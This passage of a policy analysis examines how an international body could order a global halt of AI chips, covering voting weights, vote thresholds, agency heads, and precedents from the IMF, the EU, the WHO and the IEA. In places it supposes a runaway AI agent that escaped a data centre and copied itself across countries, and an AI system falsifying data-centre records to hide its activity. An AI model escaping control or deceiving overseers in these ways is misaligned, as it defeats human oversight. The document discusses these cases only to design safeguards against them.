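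### Compute, population or contribution

Weighting votes by compute gives the most votes to the states that would have to switch off the most machines. It can also speed up a decision, because two or three large host states may hold enough votes to decide, so officials need not wait for instructions from dozens of capitals. But the founders would first have to agree on which state to credit with each machine's compute.

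*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. But owners often build data centres abroad and rent out much of what they build. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 roughly a fifth of China's compute supply was in machines that Chinese firms used remotely. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese laboratory rents it, all three countries have some claim to the votes for its chips. Location seems the best basis for assigning votes on a halt, because Malaysian officials would have to close the data centre, though much of the cost would fall on the American owner and the Chinese tenant.

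If votes are weighted by AI chips, each country's share depends on whether the chips are measured by number or by computing power. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's estimates that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. Weighting by number would therefore give China nearly twice as many votes as weighting by computing power.

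Some chips are also missing from the official record. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If votes were weighted by compute, the Chinese government would have a reason to declare those chips, since each one would add to its votes. A complete register would make a halt much easier to check. But the same incentive would do harm over time, because a government could gain influence over halts by building more data centres, which would give a runaway program more places to run.

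Population is much harder to hide or buy. If votes were proportional to population, India and China, each with more than a sixth of the world's people, could together block a two-thirds decision, while the United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that votes follow the square root of population. He reasoned that one citizen's chance of swinging a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so this rule would give citizens of large and small countries about equal influence. India would then have about twice as many votes as the United States instead of four times as many. The United States would still be giving other countries most of the say over its own data centres.

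Contribution means the money each member pays in. It is easy to measure, but it has little to do with the danger or the cost of a halt unless the money also pays compensation for false halts. Members that paid more into such a fund would lose more from a mistaken order, which would be a fair reason to give them more votes. However, rich states can buy influence more easily than poor ones. Using data on more than 60 international organisations since 1920, Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that where votes have a fixed price, they cost richer countries less relative to the size of their economies. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much by that measure.

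### Shares of votes and voting power

In 1958, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, but no power to affect some of its decisions. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. This gave Luxembourg almost 6 per cent of the votes, roughly thirty times its share of the population. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

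For decisions without a Commission proposal, the treaty also required that the 12 votes come from at least four members. The three largest countries then needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg, so this requirement gave Luxembourg influence that its weighted vote had not.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure such influence. For each member, his method counts the groups that have enough votes to pass a motion but would fall short if that member left. A member's Banzhaf index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts. For proposals from the Commission in 1958, the index is about 24 per cent for each of the three large countries, 14 per cent each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

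Suppose an AI agency has five members, A to E, with 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the compute and the same shares of the votes. If a halt order needs 67 per cent, A has a veto, because the others have only 50 between them. A needs 17 more to pass the order, which it can get from B alone or from C together with either D or E. D and E together have only 15. Eleven different groups can pass the order. A is indispensable in all 11, B in five, C in three, and D and E in one each. These counts add up to 21, so A's index is 11/21, or about 52 per cent.

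If the order needs 85 per cent, B also gets a veto, because the other four have only 80 per cent. A and B then need the support of either C or both D and E, so only five groups can pass the order.

| Member | Share of votes (%) | Voting power if 51% needed (%) | Voting power if 67% needed (%) | Voting power if 85% needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 79 | 52 | 33 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 24 | 33 |
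| C | 15 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Groups able to order a halt, out of 32 | | 15 | 11 | 5 |

At 51 per cent, A needs only one partner, which can be any other member, so B has no more power than E despite having four times as many votes. A higher threshold takes power from A and gives much of it to B. It also means that fewer combinations of members can order a halt.

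The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Real governments have allies and rivals, so the index cannot predict how a council will vote. It is more useful for finding faults in a rule before anyone signs it, such as a member whose vote can never change the outcome.

### Whether the United States could decide alone

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset in March 2025, and China 15 per cent. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. In October 2026 Epoch AI, drawing on customs records, estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent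 in China, including the chips China makes itself.

On either estimate, pure compute weights would let the United States order a global halt alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Like Luxembourg, every other member would have votes that could never change the result. The United States could also block any halt, because on Epoch AI's figures the rest of the world would have only 28 per cent of the votes. China would have no reason to join an agency in which American officials could legally order Chinese data centres to close but no coalition could order American ones to close.

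The shares can also change quickly enough to undermine an agreement. Banyan Hill reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If states had agreed on a two-thirds rule at the end of 2024, with weights that followed the compute supplied since 2022, the United States would have needed at least one partner at first but none by mid-2026.

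A higher threshold would make American officials look for partners, but they might not need China. At 85 per cent, they would need another 13 percentage points of the vote, and countries other than the United States and China have about 18. China could block a halt alone only if the threshold were above 90 per cent, and at that level many small groups of countries could block one too.

China's influence would depend heavily on whether the other countries voted together. Suppose, for simplicity, that six of them have 3 per cent each and that a halt needs 85 per cent. If they vote separately, China's Banzhaf index is about 35 per cent, more than three times its 10 per cent share of the votes, because the United States needs only one of the six if China agrees and five if it does not. If the six always vote together, China's index drops to zero, because the United States and the bloc can order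 a halt with their combined 90 per cent, and the United States and China, with 82 per cent, cannot do so unless the bloc joins them.

Such a bloc is at least conceivable. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment, so that the world depends less on the United States and China. The same article says those two countries control 90 per cent of compute. At that share, they could together pass a halt at the 85 per cent threshold without the bloc's support. Whether the rest of the world had a veto would thus depend on a few percentage points of disputed data, so governments would have good reason to fight over how compute was counted.

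### The IMF's high threshold

The IMF, which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, gives each member votes mainly in proportion to its quota, the sum it contributes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and no other member has half as many. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, but changes to quotas and amendments to the founding treaty need 85 per cent. The United States can therefore block these alone, although the treaty does not call this a veto. In 1978, when the American share had fallen to about a fifth, members raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 per cent, which allowed the United States to keep blocking them as its share fell further.

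The US power to block delayed a shift of IMF votes towards China and other fast-growing economies. The IMF's governors approved the shift in December 2010, but it took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress did not consent until the end of 2015.

An 85 per cent rule may suit decisions that should be rare and slow, such as changing the agency's own powers. It is a poor rule for starting a halt, because members with just over 15 per cent of the votes could block one while a dangerous program spread. It would be more useful for extending a halt for a long period, when members have time to argue and the cost of idle chips has been rising for weeks.

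### Two majorities at once

The European Union now counts both states and people. Since November 2014, most measures that the Commission proposes have needed the votes of 55 per cent of member governments (currently 15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A law therefore needs the support of several smaller countries as well as enough of the large ones. The oil-importing states that agreed in 1974 to share supplies in a crisis also combine equal votes with votes weighted by oil consumption.

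A halt could require the votes of both a majority of members and members holding two thirds of the compute. The United States could not order a halt alone, because it would need the votes of many other members. States with few chips could not impose one either, because they could not reach two thirds of the compute without the United States, which would therefore have a veto.

Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent of the EU's population, so they could otherwise defeat any measure on the population test. To prevent this, the EU treaty requires a blocking minority to include at least four members. If fewer than four vote against a measure, it passes even if it fails the population test. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, no state, including the United States and China, could block a halt alone. The United States would need three partners, however much compute it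 had, but it would lose only when it was almost alone. China, with far less compute, could easily lose a vote.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an even closer model because it restricted a widely used technology. Parties can use what the treaty calls an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the result binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adjustments don't need to be ratified, and no government can opt out of one while remaining a party to the treaty.

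The Montreal Protocol originally required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and these had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This weighted votes by use of the dangerous product, much as a compute-based rule would. It gave industrial countries great influence because they used most of the chemicals. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a requirement that the two-thirds majority include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. They also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change to safer chemicals, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

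An AI treaty could follow the same division of labour. States would ratify a text that listed the kinds of chips a halt could cover and its maximum length. A double majority could then order a particular halt without asking national parliaments again. Just as an adjustment cannot add a new chemical, an order could not cover hospital scanners or last longer than members had accepted. The protocol also offers a model for the double majority, which could require a majority of the main host states and a majority of all other states.

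The protocol's timetable is too slow for an emergency. Parties must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that considers it, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice of the decision. Because the parties have so far agreed on adjustments by consensus, nobody knows how a large country would respond to losing a vote.

### Intelsat and a plan to copy it

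Some researchers recommend Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model for advanced AI. The United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members invested capital and held votes based on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that this gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

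The United States still could not take the most important decisions alone. On fourteen kinds of decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

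A threshold that falls over hours rather than days could be useful for a halt. An order might need 80 per cent of the votes in the first two hours and 60 per cent after six. Opponents would have time to question the evidence but would gain little by stalling. But supporters with a weak case might wait for the lower threshold. To limit this, the treaty could require the certifier to repeat the finding before the threshold fell.

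Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. The model is attractive because the United States would keep primary control while its allies gained some real influence. The report presents it as a promising option alongside others and does not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

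Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and suggests figures, which the author offers tentatively and expects to be wrong in many of the details. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

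The United States could meet the two-thirds threshold alone if companies bought all the equity on sale. Only 77 per cent of the equity would then carry votes, and the United States' 52 per cent would be slightly more than two thirds of that. The only remaining restraint would be the requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty text attached to the proposal leaves out.

The provision most relevant to a halt is separate from the voting rules. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. The wording leaves unclear whether one government could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could shut down chips in Texas regardless of its share of the votes. This would deter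 a takeover, but nine governments could each cause a false halt. Requiring any three of them to act together would reduce that risk, and the United States would still be unable to prevent a shutdown.

These switches would cover only the project's own machines. Under the proposal, China would not be a founding member but would be encouraged to join later. A plan for allies could therefore halt much of the world's most advanced AI work without stopping a program that runs on chips elsewhere.

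### The charge that weights entrench the states that create the risk

Critics can object that weighting votes by compute gives the most votes to the countries whose companies build the dangerous systems. Those countries earn money from the chips and have the strongest reasons to doubt an alarm. The IMF's record supports the worry that such an advantage lasts. Druschke and Nievas calculate that high-income countries hold 70 per cent of its votes. The United States, which had the most power to lose from a weaker veto, delayed the 2010 reform for five years.

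At today's shares, the objection rules out weighting votes by compute alone, because one country could decide by itself whether its own emergency called for a halt. The objection is weaker against a rule that uses compute as one of two tests a vote must pass. Equal votes would not change who controls the data centres, and a rule that ignored that control would produce more orders that nobody carried out. The weights matter most when a large host state would reluctantly obey an order it had voted against. A clause like the EU's, which requires several opponents to block a measure, would let the halt go ahead despite that state's vote.

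How long an advantage lasts also depends on who can change the weights. At the IMF, changing quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the largest holder can protect its own position. Intelsat's first agreements were explicitly temporary and required members to negotiate new ones. These took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Forethought explains that the United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for a quick deal and control over the early decisions. It adds that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade for AI if its lead is growing.

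An AI treaty could set an expiry date for the first voting weights, after which votes would become equal unless members agreed on new weights. The states with the largest shares would then have to negotiate to keep any advantage. The treaty could also base weights on compute that existed before it was signed, so that no member could gain votes by building more data centres. But these fixed weights would reflect the real burden of a halt less accurately over time and would need regular revision. Under a two-thirds rule, a 40 per cent cap on any member's share would leave the United States with a veto. Removing the veto would require a cap of a third, or a rule that several members must join to block a decision.

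Members could also weight votes one way for starting a halt and another way for extending it. In the first hours, the main question is how many people are in danger, and a short stop costs relatively little, which favours equal votes or votes weighted by population. The cost to owners and customers grows with every day the chips stand idle, so the case for weighting votes by compute is much stronger when members vote on an extension.

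## An agency head who acts first and a council that confirms

A treaty could also let the head of the agency issue a provisional order without a prior vote, and the council would decide afterwards whether to confirm it. One official with a trained staff and a prepared text can decide within an hour or two, which is usually faster than fifteen governments can.

The main argument for this arrangement is that evidence improves as investigators go through the records, while the cost of idle chips mounts. Most owners and customers could catch up on the work lost in a two-day halt, but a two-month halt would bankrupt some of them. It is therefore reasonable to accept a quick, fallible decision for a short halt and demand a council vote for a long one.

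However, the official's decision would probably carry a lot of weight even though it was provisional. By the time the council met, it would be deciding whether to restart machines that had already stopped. A delegate who voted to restart them would share the blame if the danger turned out to be real, so a council might confirm an order it would not have issued itself.

A very short order would also achieve little, because switching off a chip does not delete the program it was running. In the example of the agent with copies in four countries, each copy is also stored on disk and could start again when the power came back. The order has to last long enough for investigators to find and remove the copies, or at least to tell the council how many there are.

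### A council of fifteen and a 30-day limit

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban work towards such AI. The draft comes with a warning that its drafters are not well versed in international law and that its numbers are guesses.

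Article III sets up an agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council have their own seats, and the treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and two thirds of the council, or ten members, must attend. If only ten attend, six votes are enough even when nobody abstains, so six governments could outvote the United States and China.

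Members who expect to lose could stay away instead. If all five permanent members boycotted a meeting, the other ten would still make up a quorum, but if a sixth member joined the boycott, the council could not vote. A provisional measure would then lapse unconfirmed. A treaty could prevent this by waiving the quorum for emergency votes, provided every member had received notice of the meeting.

The council appoints the agency's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Director-General can change three kinds of limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk: the amount of computation a training run may use, the size at which a group of chips comes under monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes last 30 days and then need the council's approval. The council first tries to reach a consensus. If it hasn't after 24 hours,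 it votes, and the change needs a majority of those present and voting.

The 24-hour rule may be the draft's most useful idea for a halt, because a member that refuses to join a consensus can delay the decision by only a day. But the draft does not state whether an emergency change ends if the council votes against it on the second day or runs for its full 30 days. This gap would matter much more for a halt than for a research rule, because data centres could sit idle for four more weeks after the council had rejected the halt.

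### Why pausing a training run is not a chip halt

None of the Director-General's three emergency powers can stop chips in general. Lowering the training limit restricts the development of new models but leaves existing ones running. Lowering the monitoring threshold subjects more machines to inspection but does not switch any off.

Article IV comes closer. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires members to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause one training run or a whole class of them until it considers them safe. The article sets no time limit on the pause and does not specify who in the agency may order it or whether the council must confirm it.

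The power covers only training, and the agent that escaped from the Virginia data centre has already been trained. Pausing every training run worldwide would not stop any of its copies, and might leave more idle chips for it to rent.

One provision of the draft treaty, in Article VII, does require chips to be turned off. If the agency cannot get sufficient assurance that nobody is using certain AI hardware for banned work, the hardware must be turned off and stay off, with inspectors or other approved methods to confirm it. The provision covers failures of inspection, not emergencies. It might apply to a data centre where a program was falsifying the records, but it would be an awkward basis for closing a thousand others where inspectors had found nothing wrong.

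Still, the treaty would set up much of what a halt requires. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites and register the location, type and number of the chips. The Director-General would then know where to send an order, and inspectors could check whether operators had obeyed it.

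To let the agency halt chips, the drafters would have to extend its emergency authority to cover running models as well as training them. They would also have to list exempt uses and set a deadline for host states to act. The order should expire much sooner than 30 days, and the Director-General should not be able to renew it by reissuing it. For example, a clause might let the Director-General stop the chips at named sites for 72 hours, require the council to meet within 12 hours and vote within 36, and end the halt immediately if the council voted against it.

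Members would be wise to settle this before signing, because Article XIV would let any one member block the addition to the main text later.

### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar ban with a much smaller council. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their Executive Council would start with only the United States and China but could admit other countries. The United States and China would both have to agree to any new measure, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections. Countries outside the council could join the agreement and take part in the council's debates if invited, but they could not vote.

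The head of the technical body could make the same three kinds of emergency change, again for 30 days, after which both governments would have to approve them. According to the notes to the agreement, the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The head could therefore start a change without either government's approval, but the notes suggest that either government could cancel it as early as the first day.

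Under this rule, a chip halt would begin by default, and the United States and China could each veto it. It could begin very quickly because neither government would have to act first. The rule would also directly involve the two countries with most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues argue that such a council reflects where the power lies and that the agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. But either government could cancel an order to stop its own chips, while Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil would have to obey orders they could not vote on.

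The enforcement rules are similarly unequal. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an accused member has five days to respond, and the council can then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also act on their own if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They can impose trade restrictions and visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, launch narrow cyber or military attacks, which the council reviews. Because the council decides by consensus, it could not find against the United States or China without that government's consent. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and leverage to restrain the other.

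This agreement would also need additions to cover a general halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it concentrates on preventing training, and that governments would need more invasive controls if someone had already trained a system that was dangerous to run.

### How the World Health Organization declares emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has the longest experience of letting one official declare a global emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". An expert committee advises the Director-General but cannot overrule the decision. The declaration alerts governments and can help to release money and vaccines. The accompanying recommendations are non-binding under the regulations and expire after three months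 unless the Director-General extends them.

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014, eight months after the first case and five months after the official report, according to *Will Africa's future epidemic ride on forgotten lessons from the Ebola epidemic?*. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* says the outbreak met the legal conditions for a declaration in March, and links the hesitation to WHO's overreaction to the 2009 flu pandemic. *Learning from Ebola Virus* notes that the Director-General, Margaret Chan, had already been accused of alarmism.

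Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, draws a different explanation from internal WHO documents and interviews. He argues that by 2014 health officials had come to see Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a threat to global security, so they ranked it low when sorting new risks. An AI agency could fail in either way. A head who had once ordered a false halt might hesitate at the next alarm, and staff who classed a runaway agent as an ordinary hacking case might never report it to the head.

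The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China, and its members disagreed. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare an emergency, after confirmed cases had risen more than tenfold in a week. An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. But it also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so it is hard to know how much the week's delay mattered.

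Tedros was bolder with mpox in 2022. In June the committee agreed that the outbreak was not an emergency. Reported cases rose from 3,040 to more than 16,000 between that meeting and the next, on 21 July, according to WHO (2022). This time the committee split, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour, Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* reports, and two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's support. He could not have made the declaration that day if he had needed a majority of the experts.

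WHO Africa reports that a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of a rare form of Ebola on 15 May 2026. By 17 May Tedros had consulted the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda and declared an emergency, without first convening the committee. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him telling WHO's members that no Director-General had done this before. The regulations allow it when the affected states agree that there is an emergency. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee gives its views before the Director-General decides.

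A halt rule could copy this procedure. The Director-General would act alone if the host states consented, but would need a quick expert opinion if any of them objected. An objection alone could delay the order but not block it.

The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). But WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that when the committee met in August, Uganda, which the same declaration covered, had found no new cases since 16 July. Uganda had begun with only two confirmed cases, while fighting hampered health workers in eastern Congo. Local conditions and the work of national officials affected the outcome far more than the date of the declaration. A halt order would likewise depend on what officials in each host state could do.

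WHO's record is a better guide to how one official decides than to whether states would obey. Governments tolerate a Director-General who acts quickly partly because they can ignore the advice, yet the United States has still rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations. Governments would surely want tighter limits on an official whose orders were binding.

### Pressure, capture and deception

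One official is easier to pressure than a council, and money is an obvious way to do it. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) quotes the Swiss health minister as saying that WHO's budget had fallen by about 21 per cent. The United States, which had given notice that it would leave, still owed about $260 million. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the council's members would fund the technical body, so at first it would depend entirely on the two governments whose chips it might most need to stop. A reserve fund that members paid into in advance would help because they could not withdraw the money during a dispute over a halt.

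An official can also come to serve one group of states without being openly threatened. Both draft agreements allow the Director-General a second term, which gives the official a reason to please the governments that will decide on reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

The book's draft lets the council recall a captured Director-General by a two-thirds vote. But governments can also use recall to punish independence. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its head, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post. A treaty could suspend the power of recall while a provisional order was in force. The council would lose little, because it could still end the order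 by voting against it.

Deception is harder to guard against, because an honest and independent official can still fall for forged evidence. A government might invent an emergency to stop a rival's work, or an AI system with access to a data centre's records might alter them to hide its activity. A short expiry on the halt order limits the damage from a false halt to a few days and gives investigators time to find the forgery. It also reduces the risk that emergency powers will outlast the emergency, but it doesn't help if the agency head fails to order a halt that is needed.

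Requiring a second signature would reduce false halts but increase missed emergencies. Suppose an official wrongly orders a halt in 10 of every 100 false alarms and fails to order a halt in 10 of every 100 real emergencies. If a second official of equal skill must also sign, and the two make their mistakes independently, they wrongly order a halt in only 1 of every 100 false alarms but miss 19 of every 100 real emergencies. If any two of three such officials can order a halt, both error rates are about 3 in 100.

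Real officials would not be so independent. If all three relied on the same company's records, one forgery could mislead them all, and the extra signatures would add little. At least one of them should have a separate source, such as inspectors who measure a building's power use themselves.

Who signs the order also matters. Scher and colleagues would require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before any training run above 10²² operations, so either could block it. If a halt needed the same two signatures, either inspector could block the halt, and the two governments would regain the veto they hold in the Security Council. Choosing three technical officials from three different countries as the signatories would avoid this.

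Most of these safeguards restrain an official who is too eager to act, yet WHO's heads have more often been criticised for acting late. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency* recounts that the 2019 declaration over another Ebola outbreak in Congo came nearly a year after the outbreak began, and after WHO's committee had declined three times to recommend one. An AI treaty could require the Director-General to answer any formal warning within six hours, with a signed decision and reasons that the council would see. The official would then have to defend refusing to order a halt as well as ordering one.

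## Halts triggered automatically by conditions agreed in advance

An agency head who must give reasons for refusing a halt can still refuse. An automatic trigger starts the halt when an agreed condition is met, which is meant to leave less room for refusal.

Automatic triggers let governments negotiate the condition for a halt years ahead, while they are calm and no halt is imminent. They do not yet know whose laboratory will have the accident, so they have some reason to choose a rule they could accept whether the accident is their own or another country's. Once the condition is met, the halt needs no vote, so a government cannot stall it by withholding one. The halt also places no blame on any country, because the same condition would have had the same effect anywhere. A Chinese or American leader could therefore comply without appearing to give in to a rival.

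The argument that states can agree on conditions in advance because they don't know whom the conditions will bind is weaker for AI than for most dangers. The United States and China already know that most of the chips are on their territory and that most accidents will probably start there. Smaller states know this too, and may readily agree to conditions that will mostly bind others.

### The reversed default and the certifier

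Few triggers are completely automatic. Most use a reversed default, under which the measure takes effect unless governments vote it down within a short time. Suppose a council of fifteen needs nine votes to act. If it must vote to start a halt, seven members can prevent one by abstaining, staying away or waiting for instructions. Under a reversed default, the same inaction ensures that the halt goes ahead.

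The harder it is for the council to stop a halt, the more power passes from its voters to the certifier, who declares that the condition has been met. If stopping a halt takes a unanimous vote, the certifier in effect decides alone. The certifier can also prevent a halt by declaring nothing, because the council then has nothing to vote on.

Four international arrangements already use a reversed default, each with a different certifier.

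| Arrangement | What starts the clock | Time allowed for stopping it | Votes needed to stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sharing (1974) | Agency staff find a 7 per cent loss of supply | 8 days | 60 per cent of weighted votes and 23 of 30 countries | Apparently never activated |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran (2015) | A party to the nuclear deal reports a serious breach | 30 days | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | Used in 2025; Russia and China call it unlawful |
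| Chemical weapons inspections (1993) | A member asks for an inspection | 12 hours | 31 of 41 votes | No known request |
| World Trade Organization rulings (1995) | Judges issue a report | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal | Every member present, including the winner | Routine until 2019 |

### Why the oil trigger has stayed unused

After the oil crisis of 1973, a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil in an emergency. The emergency measures in their treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, apply when the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, supplies equal to 7 per cent of its normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and those with more than their share of oil must supply the others. At a loss of 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. A separate trigger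 protects a single country that loses more than 7 per cent.

The IEA's staff, the secretariat, make the finding. A committee of governments must meet within 48 hours to check the data and report within another 48. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. If it does nothing, the measures stand and members have 15 days to carry them out. Eight of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table can keep the measures in place by not voting to stop them.

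The drafters also planned for a secretariat that is reluctant to make findings. Any member may ask for a finding, and if the secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the Board, which can start the measures by an ordinary majority. Governments can therefore overrule a refusal to make a finding more easily than they can overrule a finding.

Calculating whether a loss has reached a threshold such as 7 per cent involves judgement, according to the IEA's official history. The secretariat compares normal supplies, taken from governments' monthly statistics, with disrupted supplies, which it must partly estimate. A 1979 case concerning Sweden raised the question of how the secretariat should make a finding. The IEA's first executive director, Ulf Lantzke, answered in a letter to member governments in June 1980. The treaty refers to a group or country that "sustains"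 a loss, which Lantzke took to mean a loss that lasted long enough for sharing to help. He excluded strikes, ordinary market movements and any interruption he expected to end soon.

His reason was that a test had shown sharing might need about three months to balance supplies. But his reading meant that the secretariat could decline to make a finding even when supplies had fallen by more than 7 per cent. The executive director makes the findings, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*, so in practice one person has that discretion.

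Outsiders doubted the data as well. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* that data errors cast doubt on whether the system could work. Two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IEA still found no shortage that justified using emergency reserves. An angry Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990), called the 7 per cent trigger arbitrary and too loosely measured.

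The sharing system appears never to have been used. Members did not turn to it in the crisis of 1979 to 1981, and in 1991 they released oil from their reserves instead. In 1995 the Board decided that even after a 7 per cent loss it would normally consider lighter measures first. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions since 1974 and describes them as decisions that members take after an assessment of the market.

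The sixth began in 2026, in conditions that seem to fit the trigger. A war in the Middle East broke out on 28 February, and exports through the Strait of Hormuz soon fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) puts the loss above that of 1973. The trigger counts only supplies to members, and much of the Gulf's oil goes to non-members such as China and India, so the group lost less than the total. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. By mid-October they had released about 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

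The unanimous decision came eleven days after the war began, three days more than the trigger allows for objections. A trigger saves little time when every government wants to act. It should be most useful when governments disagree, but a certifier who answers to them may then be reluctant to use it. Severity also matters. Compulsory sharing means rationing at home and giving oil away, and the members have always chosen something milder. A chip halt is also severe, so its certifier would probably look for reasons to wait. A short halt with sensible exemptions would be easier to declare.

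### Iran and the dispute over who may pull the trigger

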